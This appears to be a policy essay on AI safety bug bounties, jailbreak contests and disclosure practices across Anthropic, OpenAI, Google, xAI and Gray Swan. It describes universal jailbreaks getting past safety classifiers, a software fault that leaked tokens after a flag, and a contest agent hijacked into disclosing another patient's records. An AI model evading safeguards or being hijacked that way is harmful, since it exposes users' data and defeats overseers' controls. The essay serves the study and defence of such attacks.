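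So OpenBSD's stock of flaws was finite and slowly shrinking. It took at least 2.6 years for people to find half the original flaws. The researchers had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest, and six of the seven models they tried did not fit the data well enough. But the main result held up over a longer period. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both became less vulnerable as they aged. They also warn that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

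### How far this carries over to AI models

Rescorla's objection depends heavily on slow patching, and a company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have that problem. It can change the safeguards for every user at once without telling anyone how the attack worked. Rescorla acknowledged that private fixes might make finding flaws worthwhile. When C_pub is close to zero, almost any chance of rediscovery makes a flaw worth fixing.

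Fixing a jailbreak can burden innocent users. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. A fix is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds this burden, which may not be true for an obscure jailbreak that no attacker would ever rediscover. Open-weight models are closer to Rescorla's original case, or worse, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for one company's model can also expose other companies' models that share the weakness.

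The number of weaknesses left to find depends on what counts as one. If every harmful prompt counts separately, the number is practically endless and fixing them one by one achieves nothing. But if a fix blocks a whole class of attacks, a few reports may be enough to remove many weaknesses. For example, if 20 weaknesses remain, in four classes of five, four reports could clear them all, provided that each concerned a different class and each fix covered everything in it. Rescorla explicitly exempted research into new classes of flaw from the objection, and reports of new classes in AI models deserve the highest rewards.

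In practice, fixes seem to generalise only partly. xAI closed the gap in Grok's safeguards against biological misuse but not the gaps in the other four areas FAR.AI tested, and the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had responded to earlier ones. We would expect this if each fix blocked the reported attack and similar ones but left other weaknesses in place.

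Developers also replace models too quickly for the slow depletion of flaws that Ozment and Schechter observed in OpenBSD. After seven and a half years, 61 per cent of OpenBSD's code was unchanged, so most of the system still benefited from fixes made in the first year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6. A bounty report on a model that is replaced so soon has lasting value only if the developer uses it to train and test later models.

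Developers can measure whether training on reported attacks protects a model against others of the same kind by training on some and testing on the rest. OpenAI came close to this when it compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, because half the attacks came from a model it had not used to train Astra. Astra did much better than Sol, but the improvement may not extend to a method that nobody has reported yet.

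## How AI bounties work and what they have found

A software company can usually reproduce a reported flaw and fix it. Weaknesses in an AI model are rarely as easy to reproduce and fix, and AI companies took several years to decide which ones to pay for.

### From bias bounties to jailbreak bounties

AI bounties are older than the 2023 pledge. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed them for bias and safety problems, and Twitter ran one in 2021 for bias in its photo-cropping algorithm.

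OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the pledge. A day after the announcement, the bounty platform Bugcrowd listed 14 flaws with an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023). But the bounty covered only conventional security flaws, and its rules as of July 2024 excluded jailbreaks and nearly everything else about what a model writes. OpenAI explained that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. People could report them on a separate form, usually without payment. OpenAI's safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules, did cover this research.

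OpenAI was right that a jailbreak is harder to patch than a faulty line of code, so fixes are likely to be slow. Companies still have reason to pay for reports, because they can learn from one long before they have a fix. In August 2024 Anthropic, which had already run an invitation-only bounty on its released models, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. All participants worked from the same list of forbidden questions, and the payment depended on how many of them an attack could get answered. The list made an open-ended problem measurable, but Anthropic paid only for failures resembling the questions on it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a round in May 2025 that raised the top reward to $25,000, and by the start of 2026 it had risen to $35,000.

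### One report, from application to retest

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, as of May 2026, a microbiologist who thinks they can get past the classifiers on the company's latest model first has to apply to take part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the 2024 round, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement.

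If Anthropic accepts the microbiologist, they sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they cannot reveal the test questions or the names of other participants. They also need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic can indefinitely keep, use and publish whatever the microbiologist submits.

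The microbiologist then receives a set of harmful biology questions and free access to the newest model, with the classifiers that protect it in public use. The aim is to find one method that gets detailed answers to the whole set, and a trick that works on only one question earns little or nothing. The microbiologist submits a successful method through HackerOne. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later rounds in which participants also had to document how they developed their method and estimate how long it took. Participants in these rounds also received retired questions with their marking schemes, and the quality of reports improved.

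Triage has to check the quality of the answer as well as whether the model complied, because a jailbreak often makes a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Anthropic therefore compares each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An AI grader lists the key facts in the unguarded model's answers and counts how many appear in the submitted one. To pass, the submission must cover at least half as many of those facts as the unguarded model typically does.

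The payment depends on how many answers pass and how detailed they are. In the later rounds, each answer with at least 75 per cent of the detail an unguarded model would give raised the reward by a further 5 per cent. The jailbreak must be new, and Anthropic alone decides whether it qualifies.

Fixing a weakness can take much longer than paying the person who reported it. Attacks on one generation of classifiers showed that it judged questions and answers separately, so it missed harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues had one classifier read both, since blocking the reported prompts would not have solved the problem, and then opened the new system to another round of attacks. This supports OpenAI's point that such problems need research, but also shows that a company can use a bounty to direct that research.

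Failed attacks are useful too. Anthropic tested later classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from its human red-teaming, all from people whose attacks had never been used in training. This measured how well the classifiers worked against new attackers, though a future attacker may still try something that none of these people did.

### What the programmes pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It mostly covers agents and accounts. For example, an attacker's text might take over a user's agent and make it leak private data. To qualify, this attack must work at least half the time. Two teams triage the reports and can move them between this programme and the older security bounty. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 and notes that the security bounty's rules also apply to the new programme. As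 of 2024, those rules required finders to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days.

The Safety Bug Bounty does not cover jailbreaks, but OpenAI has run private campaigns for some of them. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological misuse into a standing programme, the Bio Bounty, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

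Anthropic did not mention payment when it opened its separate HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. People can also report universal jailbreaks on biological threats without joining the bounty, through a public form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

Google launched a separate reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections, which are hidden or hostile instructions meant to hijack an AI system. However, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, notes that Google does pay if an injection leads to a harmful action or a leak of private data. SecurityWeek gives the top reward as $20,000, while TechRadar's *Google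 launches AI bug bounties* gives it as $30,000, possibly because only one figure includes bonuses.

The best comparison that includes Meta and xAI was published in mid-2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. At that time, Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems, and xAI offered no bounties. Of the seven developers compared, only Anthropic offered money for jailbreaks.

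| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Admission and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a secrecy agreement that outlasts the fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking | None announced | Security researchers |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public, confidential until OpenAI permits release |
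| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | By application, with a secrecy agreement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of private data, theft of models | $20,000 or $30,000 | Public |
| Meta (mid-2025) | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | — | Public |
| xAI (mid-2025) | No bounty | — | — |

Both companies that pay for jailbreaks concentrate on biology. This makes sense if biological weapons are the worst thing a model could help with, but this focus leaves out most of the weaknesses people have found. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were all for hacking. An ordinary bounty hunter who found one could not have claimed the $50,000, and the Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. The flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o would not clearly fit any programme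 in the table either. OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if they come with specific steps for fixing them, and a general tendency to flatter has no such steps.

The companies whose models had the weakest safeguards also offered the least incentive to find jailbreaks. FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Google's bounty programme excluded jailbreaks and xAI had no bounty when the Future of Life Institute last checked. Hunters can earn tens of thousands of dollars for jailbreaking the two models that FAR.AI could not break, but only for jailbreaks related to biology.

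OpenAI pays its largest rewards for conventional software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised the maximum in its security bounty to that amount in November 2026. This is more than three times the top reward in the Bio Bounty and about 23 times the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty. Someone skilled at both kinds of work therefore has a financial reason to look for faults in the software around the model instead of in the model itself. But the security bounty pays over $100,000 only for exceptional finds, and the usual limit for a critical flaw is $30,000 before bonuses.

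### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic has published far more about its results than its competitors have. Its 2024 bounty tested an early version of the classifiers on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it ran a public demonstration in which people spent a week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The bounty figures below come from the paper by Sharma and colleagues, and the demonstration figures come from Anthropic's web post of the same title, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

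| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Participants in the bounty submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, the best participant had got answers to six questions across all their reports. The estimate of 4,720 hours is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 3,242 to 7,417, because it relies on participants' own accounts of how long they worked.

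The tested system refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much too strict to sell. The result therefore showed that classifiers could resist a determined crowd, but not that they could stay useful while doing so. Participants also had reason to stop early, because they earned the reward for a question once an answer had half the detail an unguarded model would give. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme instead of defeating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues accept that a larger incentive might have produced stronger attacks.

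One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a software fault had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable if the purpose is to measure classifiers. But an attacker who wants forbidden information doesn't care which component failed. The fault would have been a residual weakness if it had reached a public product, and an outsider working for a reward exposed it.

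The demonstration began on 3 February without any prize money. Two days later Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid both prizes and gave the other two entrants a total of $25,000.

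The first success came about three days after the offer, which fits the pledge's assumption that money brings in reports. But by then participants had also had more time to learn how the system behaved, and no comparable group worked without a prize. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated its defences.

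The two tests could have had different results by luck alone. If people found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a bounty with 4,720 hours would still end with none 28 per cent of the time. The tests also used different questions and systems. Their results are therefore not enough to conclude that the second system was weaker, or that an open crowd does better than a selected one.

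Neither test cost Anthropic much. Excluding fees for survey answers and the salaries of the staff who ran the programmes, the 2024 bounty cost about $20 per estimated hour of searching, and the demonstration about $15. These averages include people who earned thousands and people who earned nothing, so they are a poor guide to whether a skilled hunter would find the work worthwhile.

### Later rounds and the jailbreaks a bounty missed

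Cunningham and colleagues report on four later systems, with eight questions in each round. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table below shows how many jailbreaks did this for all eight. An attempt is one message to the model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | All eight questions answered |
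|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Version for public use, with signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Nobody beat the 2024 defence in thousands of hours of trying, but the first row shows that participants could beat a version of it once Anthropic had cut its running costs and refusals enough to make it usable. The later system kept the same basic design, with one classifier for questions and another for answers, but it used smaller models as classifiers and refused less than 0.1 per cent of public traffic instead of 44 per cent. Participants broke it completely four times, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates.

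The discovery rate then fell with each new system, and the last one cost far less to run than the first. This is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the version for public use had been as weak as the system in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12 per cent of the time. Still, an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on it produced only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

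The rounds also differed in ways that affect the comparison. Before testing the two-stage version, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Someone whose method worked on six questions therefore had less reason to submit it, which could have lowered the number of high-risk jailbreaks even if the classifiers had not improved.

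The two-stage version shows most clearly that a bounty can go unwon while weaknesses remain. Participants sent it 569,000 messages without finding any universal jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The people the bounty attracted had not found these weaknesses with the time and tools they chose to use.

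An unclaimed reward therefore reflects who searched as much as how robust the model is. By the rule of three, the 2024 bounty puts the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate at about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. That bound is useful if the model's likely attackers resemble the participants, but it doesn't apply to a government laboratory or a criminal group with better tools.

A company can draw a somewhat stronger conclusion if it runs the same bounty on an old system and a new one. If a crowd that repeatedly broke the old system can't break the new one in the same time and for the same reward, the new one is probably harder to break, at least for people like them. Anthropic's later rounds come close to this design, but the questions and rewards changed, which undermines the comparison. Keeping four of the old questions and their payment terms in every round, alongside the new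 ones, would have made the trend easier to trust.

OpenAI's doubling of the $25,000 Bio Bounty reward is harder to interpret. The company may have raised it because nobody had claimed it, or to attract better hunters to a more capable model. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won. According to the Effective Altruism Forum critique, a successful attack had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions.

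### Public contests

Companies can also keep the pledge through contests. The best-known series is run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its first contest, in September 2024, participants broke chatbots from every developer. They broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, and usually broke the best-defended commercial models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, gave this account in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

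Gray Swan then moved on to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces. In one example, an agent with access to medical files disclosed another patient's records. This failure differs from a forbidden answer about weapons because the harm comes from what the agent does with its access, and the information may be harmless in the right hands. The organisers added successful attacks to continuously updated benchmarks and rankings, so developers could use one contest's findings to test later models.

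Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents through the content they read while working. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Meta thus helped pay for attacks on agents, although its own bounties, as of 2025, covered only privacy and security flaws. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign secrecy agreements and sometimes work on models without safeguards.

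A contest's prize money is an even poorer guide to a model's weaknesses than a bounty's. The organisers usually divide a fixed sum among whoever does best, so $300,000 in winnings could follow from a few minor failures or many serious ones. It is more useful to know how many attempts people made, how many succeeded against each model, and how much harm the successful ones could have done. However, because everyone in a contest attacks several companies' models under the same rules, the results can show which model is easier to break, which a bounty run by a single company cannot.

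The original contest also supports the argument for recruiting unusual searchers. Its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom an AI company probably wouldn't have thought to hire as a red-teamer. But such people may now find it harder to contribute, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot. Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to test leading models. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, which Fredrikson attributes to hard work by the company. The new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent without years of experience. Fredrikson heads a company that depends on volunteers and so has a reason to say this, but the Melbourne lawyer's success supports the claim.

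### Six rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has produced few visible results. Days after its public launch in March 2026, Bugcrowd showed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. By June there were six, according to the Effective Altruism Forum critique, and the average over the previous three months had dropped to $250, the programme's minimum payment. If all four later rewards fell within those three months, OpenAI had paid roughly $2,000 in total, just over a quarter of what it offers for a single serious report.

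How slow this rate is depends on when the programme began. The critique dates it to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. A private trial before the public launch might explain both dates. Outsiders earned about two rewards a month counting from March 2026, or about one every two months counting from July 2025. They had earned 417 rewards from the security bounty by March 2026, or about 12 a month since its launch in April 2023. The safety programme's lower rate is unsurprising, because the security bounty covers a much wider range of flaws and has had years to attract bounty hunters.

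The critique offers three explanations for the low count. OpenAI's products may already resist most qualifying attacks, which it considers most likely, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to avoid paying. Six rewards would be consistent with any of these, so telling them apart would require knowing how many reports OpenAI had received and why it had rejected the rest. The critique found no public record of that information.

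Low payments are also a poor guide to how serious the findings are. The $250 average suggests that OpenAI judged the recent findings minor, but the company sets both the severity ratings and the rewards. The count also leaves out jailbreaks, which the programme doesn't cover, and may miss problems that OpenAI fixed after reports it didn't pay for.

The six rewards show only that OpenAI accepted six times that an outsider had found a qualifying problem worth paying for. Google's total is much larger, at more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products between 2023 and October 2025, but it also excludes jailbreaks. It shows that payment can bring in reports about the software and products built on a model, where bounties already had a long record, but not how well payment works for finding flaws in the model itself. Anthropic's rounds are still the best public evidence on that question, because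 the published results include the failures and the hours as well as the money.

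## What discourages outsiders from reporting

The small number of rewards OpenAI has paid could mean that its products are hard to break, or that people who break them don't tell the company. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

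*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an August 2026 essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes an email to xAI that reported a weakness and got no reply. Both writers find and report jailbreaks, so they would benefit from the changes they propose, and much of their evidence comes from their own dealings with companies. One unanswered email doesn't prove that xAI ignored the finding, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone has fixed the weakness and has little reason to write again. By the time of the essay, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had a bounty programme, but its rules excluded problems with models and directed people who found them to the same email address.

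Google also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can label an answer unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it. Google sent them no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if fixes do take that long, Google can't start on one until it knows about the weakness.

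### Secrecy that outlasts the fix

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for biological jailbreaks only under secrecy agreements, and Anthropic's still apply after the jailbreak is fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to keep every prompt, answer, finding and message secret, so a winner could not have announced the win. Many jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn the other companies.

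There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed. Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to people who want help with dangerous tasks, and the developer may need months to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

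Some reasons for secrecy still apply after a fix. The developer may have blocked only the reported version, and a detailed description could help someone build a variant or attack another company's model. But these risks don't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers.

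Anthropic sets much shorter limits when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to wait. Jailbreaks often lack the definite patch that software flaws usually have, which could justify a longer delay for jailbreaks, but hardly a permanent one.

Anthropic's own channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is also more open. Anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about hacking than biology because of the pressure it faced after the Fable 5 suspension. There may also be a better reason for the difference, since instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, while a software exploit loses much of its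 value once people install the patch.

The evidence that confidentiality agreements put people off is mostly anecdotal. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were critical. One user wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid. People who sign without complaint are less likely to post about it, so the comments don't show how common the objection is.

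### Admission and grading

Admission by application keeps questions about biological weapons away from people who might use the answers, and the number of reports manageable. But it favours people with a record in the field. The Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's first contest might have had little relevant experience to put on a form. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests letting such people prove themselves in a test environment without sensitive information, where an AI system could grade their attempts.

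Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people outside the bounties have no safe way to send developers a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction. This is too strong in Anthropic's case, because the company has a public form. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic said when it announced the form in May 2025 that it would contact successful submitters within seven days, though it didn't explicitly offer them money.

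The developer also grades the reports. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and reserves "sole criteria and discretion" over what counts. Companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so a low grade lets them avoid embarrassment as well as a payout. A finder who disagrees has no independent body to appeal to, and the secrecy agreement prevents them from taking the dispute to the public.

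Companies have good reasons not to publish the full rubric. A rubric for a question about a pathogen has to list the facts in a correct answer, which are the facts the classifiers protect. Participants may also try to satisfy the rubric instead of defeating the safeguards, as happened in Anthropic's 2024 round. But a company can explain how it grades without revealing the answers to its current questions, as Anthropic did when it shared retired ones.

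Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies. Anthropic's draft severity scale begins to do this for hacking. Finders could then appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in published statistics. This would show whether a company systematically rated jailbreaks too low, but only if it let the expert see the dangerous answers they produced.

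### The 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires certain attacks to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too high a burden, since a weakness can do serious damage even if it can be exploited in only one scenario.

The critique overstates the rule's scope. OpenAI states the 50 per cent figure only for hijacked agents and leaked data. The programme's detailed rules, which the critique quotes, require all issues to be "consistently reproducible" but accept less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the finder can show it wasn't a fluke.

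The objection still applies to attacks that reach many people. If 10,000 people's agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 5 per cent of the time, the attacker hijacks about 500 of them. But unreliable attacks take more work to check. A triage team that wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once needs five attempts if the attack works half the time, and 59 if it works 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's exception shifts that work to the finder, who would be more likely to accept it if the company said how many successes count as proof.

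SecurityWeek reports that the top reward requires clear recommended steps or mitigations as well as a serious, reproducible problem. An outsider who can't see how the safeguards work may be able to break them without knowing how to fix them.

### When the testing breaks the rules

Someone outside a bounty program may break a company's rules just by looking for a jailbreak. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this testing. The companies wrote these terms to deter attackers, who can easily claim to be researchers. But the terms also let companies sue real researchers or close their accounts.

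The researchers knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist had investigated whether Midjourney's system copied existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

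Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, companies could sue testers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law for getting round technical protections. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite arose in ordinary security research. Their closest AI example is a copyright case in which OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had hacked its model while researching it.

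Fear of suspension also affects what people test. Many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account. Others might demonstrate something harmless rather than test for a dangerous weakness. These observations come from informal discussions among people who kept testing, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises, a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, such as protecting users' privacy and keeping a weakness confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would no longer be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. Because protection would depend on following the rules, an attacker would gain nothing by posing as a researcher.

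The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could distinguish researchers from attackers by vouching for them and taking responsibility for any misuse through their access keys, but companies would have to accept partners who may criticise them. Alternatively, a company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal and restore those of genuine researchers, though the suspension would still interrupt their research.

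OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. But in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that such protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Anthropic's bounty largely solves this problem for its participants by authorising them to attack the model. It does not solve it for anyone the company turns down.

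No company can promise immunity from criminal law. If a tester gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few gave any guidance on this. A government would have to provide legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but testing what a model will say or draw does not always count as security research.

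### The developer's own liability

A developer may also have a legal reason to avoid written reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could help someone prove negligence in court. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak and then fails to fix it may be in a worse legal position than one that never replied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this could explain silences like xAI's.

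The paper has no direct evidence that any company ignored a report to limit its liability, but it does show that developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. Ignoring reports would also be a risky legal strategy, because the finder keeps a dated copy of the email and a court might treat the silence as further negligence. An overworked safety team or a badly monitored inbox would explain xAI's automated reply just as well.

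### Too many reports

Companies that do invite reports can get more than they can read. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, restructured its software bounty from 27 July to reduce what it called "low-effort and AI-generated reports". People without a good enough record on HackerOne can now send only up to four reports while they build their record. GitHub also created a permanent invitation-only programme with faster replies and higher pay. A critical flaw earns at least $30,000 there, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. People can qualify for an invitation with one critical finding or seven minor ones.

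Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October through its bounty for open-source software, the code it publishes for anyone to use, according to the programme's rules page, quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. It had already warned in March about invented bugs and trivial reports, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

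The time spent checking false reports adds up quickly. Suppose one report in 20 is real and each takes an hour to check, so the company spends 20 hours per real flaw. If AI tools then produce five times as many false reports and no extra real ones, it spends 96 hours per real flaw. Genuine findings can cause trouble too. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne paused payouts from the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them.

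None of these decisions closed a bounty for AI models. Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws in its AI products to a separate programme. But a bounty open to every kind of jailbreak could have a worse version of the same problem. A bug report can include code that reviewers can run to see whether it works, but a fluent answer about a pathogen may be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice.

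This makes admission by application easier to defend, but filters based on past success keep out the newcomers whom Maillart and colleagues found so valuable. GitHub's approach is a reasonable compromise because a newcomer can still get into the private programme by submitting one very good finding. An AI company could similarly give every outsider a few attempts and ask for evidence that an expert or an automatic grader can check quickly.

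### One weakness in several companies' models

When a jailbreak works on many companies' models, the finder has to report it to each of them. Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The forms also collect different information, from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a research organisation that works on security. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of that sharing made public.

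Ordinary software has had a shared reporting body, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, since 1988. A finder sends it one report, and the centre contacts the affected companies, negotiates a deadline for fixes, and then publishes an advisory, so no company can bury the finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would also vet the people who submit reports, grade severity by one standard, pay bounties from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each developer takes to fix its models.

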